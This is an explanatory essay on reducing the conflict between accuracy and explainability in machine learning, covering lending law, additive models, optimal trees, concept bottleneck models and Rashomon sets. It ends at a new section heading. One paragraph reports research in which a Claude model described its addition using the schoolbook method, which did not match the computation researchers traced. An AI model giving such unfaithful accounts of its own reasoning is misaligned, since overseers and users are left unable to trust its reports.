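# Using explanation tools to reduce the conflict between accuracy and explainability in machine learning

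## The conflict between accuracy and explainability, and the technical remedy

Machine learning fits a model to past cases to predict new ones. The models that predict best often carry out computations that nobody can follow, and choosing a model that people can follow sometimes makes the predictions a little less accurate. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that studies how people can understand such models, have built many tools to reduce this conflict.

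Consumer lending is a good place to see it in numbers. A lender deciding on a credit card application wants to know how likely the applicant is to default. The traditional method is logistic regression, which gives each item in the applicant's file a weight and adds up the weighted items:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the predicted probability of default, the x's are the items (such as late payments or the share of the credit limit in use), and the b's are the weights. The left-hand side is the log-odds of default. Anyone who has the weights can work out by hand how far each item moved the score. XGBoost, a popular alternative, fits small decision trees one after another, often hundreds of them, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. An item can appear in many trees, combined with different items each time, so it has no single weight.

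In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, Zhao and Cochran (2025) built both kinds of model from the same credit bureau records for FinRegLab, a US research non-profit, and compared the predictions with how borrowers had paid. Their main score, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter; guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Logistic regression scored 0.8653 and XGBoost 0.8831. Although the scores are close, the models approved different numbers of applicants in a simulation with a cautious 3% risk cutoff. Logistic regression approved 65.18%, and XGBoost approved 2.5 percentage points more while approving at least 9% fewer of the people who went on to default. At looser cutoffs, XGBoost's gain in approvals shrank or reversed, though its reduction in approved defaulters grew. The sample also leaned towards people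 with good credit and higher incomes. Still, a lender that keeps the readable model probably turns away some people who would have repaid and lends to some who will not.

Black-box models have a different disadvantage, which is that their decisions are harder to explain. A US lender that refuses an application must state its principal reasons. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the rule, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender must include every factor that was a principal reason. One method the bureau accepts is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of applicants who narrowly passed, and to report the largest shortfalls. This method suits a scorecard, which assigns points to each factor, but XGBoost does not produce such points.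 In 2022 the bureau said that lenders using complex algorithms were not exempt from the duty to give reasons. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the duty remains, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

European law has a similar requirement. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), describes a case in which an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The court held that such a customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how, and that handing over the algorithm would not be enough.

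Banks have been somewhat cautious. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites a European Banking Authority finding that 54% of European banks used AI in credit scoring in November 2024, yet logistic regression and closely related models still dominate default risk modelling.

### The basic terms

Accuracy is how well a model predicts cases that were not in its training data. Developers set some of the data aside, train on the rest, and compare the model's predictions for the set-aside cases with what really happened. The philosophers Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, give the usual general form, an average loss over n such cases:

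(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for case i, yᵢ is the true outcome, and ℓ measures the distance between them. A lower loss means higher accuracy. ROC-AUC is a different formula, but it too needs only the predictions and the outcomes. Nothing else about the model enters into it.

A black-box model is one whose computation is too large or tangled for a person to follow, even with full access to it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) also applies the term to models that a company keeps secret. Secrecy is a separate problem, which a company can solve by publishing its code. But publishing several hundred decision trees would not help a rejected applicant understand the decision. The EU court made a similar point about algorithms.

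Explainability is the degree to which people can learn why a model gave an output, whether from the model itself or from an added tool. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, also give a stricter definition: a mathematical account of how the system turns a given input into its output. Taken alone, that standard would make every neural network explainable, because anyone with its parameters can write out the steps. With millions of parameters the result is no use to anybody. (Many authors say "interpretability" instead, often meaning only that people can read the model directly.)

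Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can easily have one property without the other.

A language model can give a plausible explanation of its answer that does not match how it computed the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum, the other determined its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1. That method is correct, but it does not match the computation the researchers found, although their tracing captures only a fraction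 of what happens inside the model. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, and learned to do sums separately. If so, the explanation would be plausible whatever the computation had been.

An explanation can be faithful even when the decision it explains is wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give a wrong answer together with a faithful explanation of it. Similarly, if a lender refuses someone because of a late payment that the credit bureau recorded by mistake, "late payment" is a faithful reason for a bad decision, and the applicant needs to hear it. A plausible but false reason would lead the applicant to fix the wrong thing. Jacovi and Goldberg think that, where explanations have legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

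### When the conflict is a real trade-off

Grote and Buchholz set two conditions for a real trade-off. The choice must be between two aims that nobody can satisfy at the same time, and it must be hard, meaning that each option is better than the other in some relevant respect. They use the example of a government that tests a policy with a randomised trial. The trial gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's effect, but it leaves half the participants with what looks like the worse deal. If another design gave an equally good estimate without that unfairness, there would be no trade-off.

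Either condition can fail. US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary model with more than 130 inputs, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest equally well, so a court could have both accuracy and readability. The choice is not hard with AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. Scientists treat its predictions as hypotheses and check them by experiment, and Grote and Buchholz think prediction comes first for now because nobody yet understands the mechanism of folding well.

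They also know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Certain statistical measures of fairness provably conflict, but those measures have exact definitions, which interpretability lacks. Researchers therefore have to find out case by case whether accuracy and interpretability exclude each other, and they dispute how large the accuracy gap usually is.

If XGBoost could yield no accurate reasons, a US lender could not lawfully use it to refuse applicants, and the choice would be easy. The choice is hard only because the law requires much less than a readable model. Under the bureau's commentary, a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant ("length of residence" is enough), and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. An added tool would only have to find the right few factors, which is a much smaller task than making hundreds of trees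 readable.

### Three technical remedies

The technical remedies are all attempts to show that a developer can achieve both accuracy and explainability, or come close. They differ in when they introduce the explanation.

**Built-in explanation.** The developer allows only models of a form that people can read, such as a sum of visible terms or a short list of rules. The explanation is then part of the computation itself, and its faithfulness is not in doubt. What may suffer is accuracy. Write L(f) for the expected loss of a model f on new cases, F for all the models a developer could consider, and R for the readable ones among them. Then

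min L(f) over R ≥ min L(f) over F

because the best member of a smaller set can tie with the best member of the larger set but cannot beat it. This concerns the best models in principle. With limited data a restriction sometimes helps, since it keeps the model from fitting noise.

**Joint training.** Here the developer leaves the form freer and changes the goal of training, typically to minimising

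L(f) + λC(f)

where C(f) measures how hard the model is to explain, for instance by how many inputs it uses, and λ sets how much that matters. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. Raising λ buys explainability, usually at some price in accuracy, and the developer decides where to stop.

In post-hoc explanation, the developer trains the most accurate model available and, without changing it, adds a separate tool to explain it. The tool may be a surrogate model, which is a simple, readable model that imitates the complex one. Or it may produce a feature attribution, which gives each input a score for how much it contributed to one prediction.

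Only the post-hoc remedy guarantees that accuracy won't change. The tool takes the model f and perhaps an applicant x, and returns an explanation. The lender still uses f(x) to decide, so the predictions don't change. Accuracy depends only on predictions and outcomes, so the lender with XGBoost keeps its score of 0.8831. The guarantee no longer holds if the lender starts using the surrogate to make decisions, because accuracy then depends on the surrogate's predictions.

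Sanderson and colleagues describe surrogates in a catalogue of ten interactions among aims that AI ethics principles commonly set: accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and transparency. A surrogate leaves the original model unchanged, so it does not reduce that model's accuracy. Differential privacy, which they cover in their entry on privacy, typically does reduce accuracy, though usually not by much, because it adds noise to a model's data, parameters or outputs. They say that developers can use surrogates but do not urge them to, and they immediately caution that the explanations may not reflect the processing inside the original model.

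Organisations can handle the conflict without explanation tools. In *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024) compare five procedures for weighing conflicting aims and documenting the choice. In one example, a bank that wants to recognise customers by voice or face can gain 5% in accuracy by using a neural network that is harder to explain. These procedures would make the bank's choice deliberate, but it would still have to give up some accuracy or some explainability.

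### From accuracy to faithfulness

Rudin argues more generally that any explanation simpler than the black box must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the black box and make the original unnecessary. A surrogate that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a person reading one explanation cannot tell whether it is among the wrong ones.

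This objection is strong against using a surrogate to explain the whole model. It is weaker against a notice to a single applicant, because the notice has to be accurate only about that applicant's decision, and leaving out other decisions does not in itself misreport them.

Her other objection seems more serious, because it applies even when a surrogate's predictions agree with the model's almost perfectly. Such agreement is weak evidence about how the model produced its predictions. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, built a linear model to explain COMPAS, with race among its inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a model that never receives it. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations.

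A lender that chooses post-hoc explanations therefore avoids a loss of accuracy but risks unfaithful explanations, which are harder to detect. The lender can measure accuracy directly by comparing the model's predictions with records of who defaulted, but those records don't include the model's true reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests of faithfulness as proxies that rest on different assumptions.

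Shanklin and colleagues give an example of how this could affect an applicant. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but add nothing unless both are present. A past delinquency independently adds 3, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5. A procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing reasons would split the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons would list the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove all 4, more than correcting either item on the notice. If that figure were wrong because of a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

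Shanklin and colleagues show that an explanation tool can go wrong if it credits each factor with whatever correcting that factor alone would change. When either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the tool would credit neither fault.

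## Models with the explanation built in

Developers can avoid reconstructing a model's reasons by choosing a model that people can read directly. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest additive models for continuous data in which inputs interact at most in pairs, and decision trees for categorical data with more complicated interactions. Neither helps much with photographs, where a single pixel means little by itself. For images and text, developers can instead train a network to compute named concepts, such as "red head", on the way to its answer, as concept bottleneck models do.

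### Additive models

In logistic regression, ten more years of age have the same effect on the log-odds at 20 as at 70. Real relationships often bend. Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2025), in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, found that the predicted size of a claim falls with the driver's age among the young, levels off in middle age and rises again among the old. An additive model can follow this pattern because it replaces each weighted item with a function:

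g(E[y]) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, b is a starting value (the intercept), and fⱼ is the function for input j. The last sum covers a few chosen pairs of inputs. The link function g puts the outcome on a scale where contributions add up, such as the log-odds for loan defaults. If every fⱼ is a straight line and there are no pairs, the model is logistic regression again.

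Statisticians have fitted such models with smooth curves since the 1980s. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) instead learns its functions from small decision trees, so they can change abruptly where the data do. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first implementation, which is part of Microsoft's open-source package of the same name.

Training starts by dividing each continuous input into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of cases, with at most 1,024 bins per input by default. Each category of a categorical input gets its own bin. By the end of training, each bin holds one number, its contribution to the prediction for any case that falls into it, so each fⱼ is a lookup table.

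Next comes boosting. All the tables start at zero, and the intercept starts at the best constant prediction, which in ordinary regression is the average outcome. The software then takes the first input and does the following:

1. It computes the residual of every case, meaning the part of the outcome that the current model misses.
2. It fits a very small tree to the residuals using that input alone. By default the tree has two leaves, so it makes a single cut.
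3. It multiplies the tree's values by a small learning rate (0.04 by default for regression) and adds them to the input's table.
4. It moves to the next input, with updated residuals, and starts again from the first input after the last.

This goes on for up to 25,000 rounds, or until predictions for held-out data stop improving. An EBM can therefore contain far more trees than an XGBoost model. It can still be readable because each tree at this stage uses at most one input, so all the trees for an input can be combined into one table.

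The learning rate is small because inputs overlap. If the first input could remove as much of the residual as possible in one step, it would absorb everything it shares with the second. Small steps in rotation divide the shared part more evenly, and Nori and colleagues say that the order of the inputs then does not matter. But the software no longer uses pure rotation by default. According to its reference page, InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, versions since February 2024 mix in greedy steps, which favour the inputs that currently help most and can improve accuracy but may change the learned curves.

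The software repeats the procedure on 16 resamples of the data and averages the tables. The spread among the 16 versions gives each curve its error bars. Resampling takes a lot of computation. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) develops a training variant that averages successive trees instead of summing them, to make such inference more rigorous. Even the ordinary procedure can be slow. *FAST* (2024), which proposes a faster way to fit additive models, reports that InterpretML took nearly four hours on a table of 9 million rows and 14 columns.

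The last stage adds pairs. In Shanklin and colleagues' credit example, a short history and heavy credit use add 4 only when both are present. Suppose the four possible combinations are equally common and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the model fits the log-odds directly by least squares. The best it can do with single inputs is to start from 1 and add 1 for each factor that is present or subtract 1 for each that is absent:

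| Applicant has | True value | Best sum of single inputs | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Short history only | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Heavy use only | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 4 | 3 | +1 |

*Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for finding such patterns. The method is also called FAST, but it is unrelated to the paper on quicker fitting. For each pair of inputs, it makes one cut on each input to divide the cases into four quadrants, then predicts the mean residual within each quadrant. It tries every combination of cuts and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. In the table above, the quadrant means match the residuals exactly, so this pair would rank near the top. The EBM software keeps the highest-ranked pairs, by default about nine for every ten inputs, and trains a two-way table for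 each pair. With 30 inputs, it would keep 27 of the 435 possible pairs.

EBMs normally leave out interactions among three or more inputs, which limits what they can model. When Krúpová and colleagues broke down XGBoost's prediction for one randomly chosen insurance case, they found interactions involving as many as eight inputs. Yet an EBM with pairwise interactions predicted claim sizes slightly better than XGBoost in their data.

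#### Reading a prediction

A small example in the software's documentation, InterpretML's *EBM Internals*, has three training cases, each with a country and a number:

| Country | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | 7 | 450 |
| Fiji | 8 | 550 |
| Peru | 9 | 350 |

The trained EBM has an intercept of 450. Its table for country holds 84.55 for Fiji and −42.28 for Peru. Its table for the number holds 42.28 below 7.5, 15.45 from 7.5 to 8.5, and −57.72 above that. The prediction for the second case is therefore

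450 + 84.55 + 15.45 = 550

This explanation is exact because the model added 84.55 for "Fiji" when it computed its prediction, so nobody has to estimate that contribution. A lender with an EBM could sort an applicant's contributions in the same way to see which ones raised the predicted risk most.

But the explanation is exact only about the model's arithmetic. Fiji and the number 8 always occur together in these data, so any two contributions that sum to 100 would fit equally well. Training produced 84.55 and 15.45, but a model with 0 for Fiji and 100 for the number would make the same three predictions, and a reader would conclude that the country was irrelevant.

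Larger datasets have the same problem whenever inputs are strongly correlated. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, generated data in which the outcome depended directly on three inputs, X₁, X₅ and X₆, and X₅ was nearly a function of another input, X₃. They trained additive models with neural networks as the functions. The average test error was 0.528 with the three correct inputs and 0.539 with X₃ in place of X₅, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. The second model's curve for X₃ would seem to show a newly found effect on the outcome, though X₃ has no direct effect. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing several models to experts, who may know which inputs could plausibly matter.

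Correlation can also hide a model's reliance on an input that people care about. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, trained an EBM to predict from census data whether a person has a high income. Sex was the fourth most important input. They then chose new training settings that penalised differences between the sexes in the rate of positive predictions, and sex fell to tenth place while ROC-AUC stayed at about 0.93. They conclude that the model relies less on sex. That may be right, but the data also include marital status and family relationship, with values such as "husband" and "wife", so the model may still get the same information from those inputs. The InterpretML reference page describes a similar effect when a developer forces one curve to go only upwards. Training may compensate through a correlated input, which hides the violation instead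 of removing it.

Pairs bring a further ambiguity. In the credit example, an applicant with both factors has a total of 4. One version of the model gets this from a pair table that holds 4 for "both" and 0 elsewhere. Another starts with an intercept of 1 and adds 1 each for the short history, the heavy use and the pair. The two versions make identical predictions for every applicant, but only the second makes a short history appear to be a risk by itself. Krúpová and colleagues point to a method that settles this by convention, moving as much as possible into the single-input tables. This makes models comparable but does not make one reading truer than the other. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that correlated inputs can also introduce pairs that do not really interact, but they expect refitting to make such pairs less important once the right pair is in the model.

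The model with 30 inputs and 27 pairs has 57 tables. Each is readable, but few people will keep them all in mind. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) see this as a reason to include as few interactions as possible. However, in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that additive models with very few inputs can miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly.

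A developer can sometimes simplify the plots with little loss of accuracy. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) trained EBMs with 92 different settings to predict bicycle rentals. They varied the maximum number of bins from 8 to 256 and the number of pairs from one to three, and accuracy remained comparable. However, the data had only five inputs, and the researchers always kept the most predictive ones.

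### Sparse decision trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests. Each case starts at the top, follows the branch that matches each result and ends at a leaf, which holds the prediction. A person can read a small tree in a minute, but it is hard to find one that predicts well.

*Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) states the goal as minimising

R(d) = (share of training cases that tree d misclassifies) + λH(d)

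where H(d) is the number of leaves and λ is the price of each leaf. With 1,000 training cases and λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth having only if it corrects more than ten cases.

The usual way to build a tree is greedy. CART, a method from 1984 that remains popular, finds the single test that best separates the outcomes, splits the data, and repeats the search within each part. It never revisits a split, and *Branches* (2024) notes that it applies the penalty only after growing the tree, when it prunes.

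A greedy search can fail when two tests are useful only together. Suppose borrowers are paid weekly or monthly, owe instalments weekly or monthly, and default only when the two schedules differ. If the four combinations are equally common, splitting on either schedule alone leaves 50% defaulters on each side. A greedy method that requires an immediate gain in accuracy greater than λ therefore stops with one leaf and an objective of 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51. The tree that uses both tests has four leaves and no errors, so its objective is 0.04.

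An optimal-tree search would find it, because it compares whole trees. There are far too many possible trees to try one by one, so the search uses branch and bound. The algorithm keeps the score of the best complete tree found so far. For each partial tree, it calculates a lower bound, a score that no extension of the tree can go below. Suppose the best score so far is 0.14, and a partial tree has five finished leaves that already misclassify 10% of all cases. Any tree that keeps those leaves scores at least 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15, so the algorithm can discard all such trees, possibly millions, without checking them.

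Other bounds rule out splitting small groups. In a problem with two classes, replacing a subtree with a single leaf misclassifies at most half of the cases that reach it. If fewer than a share 2λ of all cases reach the subtree, the replacement raises the error by less than λ and lowers the penalty for leaves by at least λ. An optimal tree therefore never splits such a group, which in the example is any group of fewer than 20 people.

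The search in *MurTree* (2020) also saves work by finding the best subtree for each group of cases once, then storing it for reuse. This works because, once a test has divided the data, the best subtree for one side does not depend on the other. Different sequences of tests can produce the same group, for example late payments and then credit use, or the reverse.

Even so, the problem is NP-complete, and large datasets with many possible cut-points remain hard. Current research mostly aims to make the search faster. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) describes a method that searches thoroughly near the top of the tree and uses greedy splitting for the lower levels, where a poor choice affects fewer cases. *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees* (2026) presents a single framework for different ways of ordering the search. "Optimal" here means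 optimal on the training data for a chosen λ, so an optimal tree may not give the best predictions for new cases.

The explanation for a decision tree's output is the path the case takes through the tree. This path shows exactly which tests the model used, but it can still be a poor guide to the decision. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has a late payment or uses too much credit. One tree tests for late payments first and another tests credit use first, and each refuses an applicant as soon as it finds a fault. Both trees make the same decision about every applicant, but if an applicant has both faults, the first tree's path mentions only late payments and the second's mentions only credit use. Correcting only the fault on the path would not change the decision.

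*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) studies trees of this kind, which divide the cases identically but test the inputs in a different order. Such trees assign different importance to the inputs and behave differently when a value is missing, and most algorithms return one of them arbitrarily. The researchers rewrite the tree as a logical formula, here "late payment or high use", which is the same whichever tree the algorithm found. From the formula, a lender could see that either fault was enough for refusal. The lender could also refuse an applicant who had a late payment but no credit-use figure, since that figure could not affect the result.

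A more basic limitation of trees and additive models is that they are only as readable as their inputs. If a tree tests whether a score from an outside company exceeds 620, a reader can follow the exact path but can't tell what produced the score. The problem is worse with images. Rudin, Chen and colleagues ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels.

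### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model divides the prediction into two steps:

ŷ = h(s(x))

The function s, usually a large neural network, turns an image or text x into scores for a list of named concepts. The function h, which can be as simple as a weighted sum, then predicts the label ŷ from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) introduced the name, and one of its tasks was grading arthritis in knee X-rays. The concepts included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, which radiologists already look for. A doctor who disagrees with a concept score can correct it and see how the grade changes.

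Training requires concept labels cᵢⱼ (whether concept j is present in case i) as well as the final labels yᵢ. In separate training, the developer fits the two functions independently, with ℓ as the loss:

s minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(sⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

h minimises Σᵢ ℓ(h(cᵢ), yᵢ)

Here h learns from the true concept labels. In a common variant, called sequential training, the developer fits s first and then trains h on the scores that s produces. Joint training fits both functions at once:

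s and h minimise Σᵢ [ ℓ(h(s(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ ℓ(sⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

λ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the label. At λ = 0, nothing ties the scores to their names, and the model is an ordinary neural network with misleading labels on one of its layers.

On the X-rays, the concept models did at least as well as an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues also tested the design on photographs of 200 bird species. There, the ordinary network misidentified about 17% of the birds, the jointly trained concept model about 20%, and the separately trained one about 24%. Joint training therefore looks like the better choice for the birds, but some of its advantage may come from a flaw called concept leakage.

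#### Concept leakage

Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information beyond what the concepts' names describe. For example, a model might have one concept, "red head", and two equally common species to distinguish, both with red heads. A model that used only the presence of a red head would have to guess. But the score is a number between 0 and 1, and a jointly trained network can use its exact value to encode the species. It might give species A a score of 0.95 and species B a score of 0.75. Both scores mean "probably a red head", but h can learn to classify anything above 0.85 as species A.

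Training on the joint loss encourages this. With the usual logarithmic loss and λ = 1, a model that scores every bird 0.99 has a concept loss of 0.01 and, because it must guess the species, a label loss of 0.69, for a total of 0.70. The model that uses the code has an average concept loss of 0.17 and a label loss that can be close to zero. Raising λ above about 4 would remove this code's advantage. But scores of 0.99 and 0.97 would carry the same information, and if h can react to such a small difference, λ would have to exceed about 68 to discourage them.

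A person who reads the scores would see nothing wrong, since the bird does have a red head. The flaw appears when someone tries to correct the model. If an expert looks at a photograph of species B, confirms that the head is red and changes the score from 0.75 to 1, the model switches from the correct prediction, species B, to species A.

Separate training removes the incentive to create such a code, because s never receives any signal about the species. Some leakage can remain in the sequential variant. For example, if species B has a slightly duller head, s may justifiably be less certain about the head, and h can learn to use that difference. Training h on the true concept labels prevents this, and rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the gradations. Both remedies can reduce accuracy, especially when the list of concepts is too short to determine the species. In that case, it is better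 to add the missing concepts.

#### Concept models for images and text today

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so many newer systems have a language model propose the concepts and use another pretrained model to score them. This makes large concept lists practical but the concept names less reliable. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) reports that the concepts these systems predict often do not match the image. It also cites a result on leakage showing that a model with randomly chosen concepts can be about as accurate as the leading concept models. With enough scores, the final layer can evidently recover the information it needs whatever the scores are called, so high accuracy is not evidence that the model relies on the named concepts.

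Their own system uses an object detector to check that a concept is visible in the training image, and it limits how many concepts the final layer can use. With about five concepts per class, it was at least 4 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods under the same limit on each of five image benchmarks. The limit makes this comparison more informative, because a few scores can carry less hidden information and are about as many as a person will read.

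The design also works for classifying text. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues inserted a layer of concepts into language models and found that the results were competitive with those of ordinary black-box classifiers and sometimes better. Sorting reviews or news articles into a few categories is a favourable case, however, because the relevant concepts are fairly easy to list. Sun and colleagues treat generating text as a harder problem.

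*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini et al., 2025) proposes two measures of leakage. One measures the extra information that the concept scores carry about the label, and the other measures the extra information they carry about one another. These measures predicted well how a model would behave when people corrected its concepts, so a developer can check for leakage before a doctor uses the model.

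In a concept model, only the second step has an exact explanation. If h is a weighted sum, anyone can see how much the score for "bone spurs" added to the arthritis grade. The step from the X-ray to that score is as obscure as in any other neural network, and the network may have responded to something that merely tends to accompany bone spurs. But the doctor can check the X-ray for bone spurs.

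## How much accuracy readable models give up

Restricting a developer to readable models can reduce accuracy, but Rudin calls it a myth that it always does. Her claim is about structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a person's age or number of late payments, where she says boosted trees and neural networks often do no better than much simpler models. She also criticises a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart has no units on its axes and isn't based on data.

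### The argument from many good models

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, give a reason to expect no loss in many cases. Their main example uses credit records that FICO, a US credit-scoring company, released for a competition in 2018. Contestants had to explain black-box predictions of who would default, and the organisers thought that no model could be both readable and accurate. The records have 23 inputs, and the two outcomes are about equally common, so guessing would be right about half the time. Very different models did almost equally well:

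| Model | Share of correct predictions | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 0.697 | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | 0.723 | 0.789 |
| 8-layer neural network | 0.722 | 0.792 |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 0.738 | 0.806 |

The two-layer model sorts the inputs into groups, such as those about missed payments, computes a small additive score for each group, and combines the scores in another small model. Its lead is weak evidence that it is more accurate, because each model's accuracy varied by about 0.02 across the ten test folds. But the black boxes show no advantage either. Even simpler models did about as well. A decision tree with seven leaves was right about 72% of the time, and an additive model with 11 inputs and no pairs reached 0.723.

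The statistician Leo Breiman called this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after a film by Akira Kurosawa in which four people give different accounts of the same murder. The Rashomon set consists of all the models in a class F whose loss is within a chosen margin ε of the best:

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ min L + ε }

Models in the set can predict equally well but work very differently. Rudin and colleagues tested this on the FICO data by shuffling one input at a time among the applicants and measuring how much each model's loss rose. Shuffling an outside risk estimate raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% but that of logistic regression by 2%. Logistic regression depended most on how much of their revolving credit applicants were using. Shuffling that input raised its loss by 23% but made no difference to the two-layer model. A lender that chooses one of these models for its accuracy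 therefore also chooses, perhaps without noticing, which reasons it gives rejected applicants.

#### Why a large set tends to contain simple models

Rudin and colleagues argue that a large Rashomon set probably includes some simple models. They treat models as points in a space, where models that make similar predictions are close together, and assume that every complex model has a simple one within some distance δ. If k separate balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set, each ball contains a simple model, because there is one within δ of its centre. The balls don't overlap, so the set contains at least k simple models.

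The same thing happens on a line. If every point on a road is within 1 km of a petrol station, a 10 km stretch must contain at least five stations, while a 1 km stretch may contain none.

The weak point is the assumption about δ. Rudin and colleagues defend it by noting that small trees can approximate deeper ones, and that any boosted-tree model is equivalent to a single, deeper tree. But that single tree may have too many leaves for anyone to read. If only large trees come close to the accurate models, the argument still guarantees "simple" models but doesn't guarantee that people can read them. It gives developers a good reason to look for an accurate readable model, but they have to find out by experiment whether one exists, as happened with the seven-leaf tree.

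#### Why noisy outcomes enlarge the set

Loan defaults are noisy because two applicants with identical files can have different outcomes if one later loses a job. Rudin and colleagues describe four steps that lead from such noise to simple models.

1. Noise makes a model's measured loss vary more from sample to sample. On 1,000 cases, the measured error rate of a model that is wrong 5% of the time has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. For a model that is wrong 28% of the time, like those on the FICO data, it is 1.4 points.
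2. The gap between performance on the training data and performance on new cases therefore grows, and a flexible model can easily fit the noise.
3. The developer notices this when testing on held-out data and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is close to the best one. The argument about balls then suggests that some even simpler models are nearly as good.

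This path is weaker with more data. With a million cases instead of 1,000, the standard error in the first step falls from 1.4 points to less than 0.05, so the developer has much less reason to simplify. A lender with millions of records can rely on this path less than one with ten thousand.

Noise also narrows the gap in accuracy between models, and more data does not remove this effect. Suppose one model predicts the underlying pattern correctly in 95% of cases and another in 90%, and chance then reverses 30% of the outcomes. The first model will be right in 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 68% of cases, and the second in 66%. The first model's lead has fallen from five points to two, so if the margin ε is two points, the second model now belongs to the Rashomon set.

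Rudin and colleagues therefore expect simple models to do well when chance strongly affects the outcome, as in predicting loan defaults, hospital readmissions or crimes that someone may commit years later. They say many models also do well when the classes are far apart. The labels of handwritten digits, for example, contain little noise, yet almost any method can tell the digits apart.

The argument gives no reason to expect a simple, accurate model when outcomes follow a complicated rule with no noise. The Rashomon set can then be tiny, and it may contain no simple models. Rudin and colleagues point out that this is the case when a simpler model, or surrogate, is built to imitate a black box. The black box's outputs contain no chance element, so every simplification is likely to reduce the surrogate's agreement with them. A readable model trained on the real outcomes does not have to reproduce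 the black box's quirks. The same seven-leaf tree could predict defaults as well as the boosted trees and still be a poor copy of them.

They advise using readable models by default, but they allow exceptions. These include tasks that a model performs perfectly, tasks where nobody needs a reason for the output (such as outlining an organ in a medical image), and tasks where a readable model is impractical to build.

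### Comparisons across many datasets

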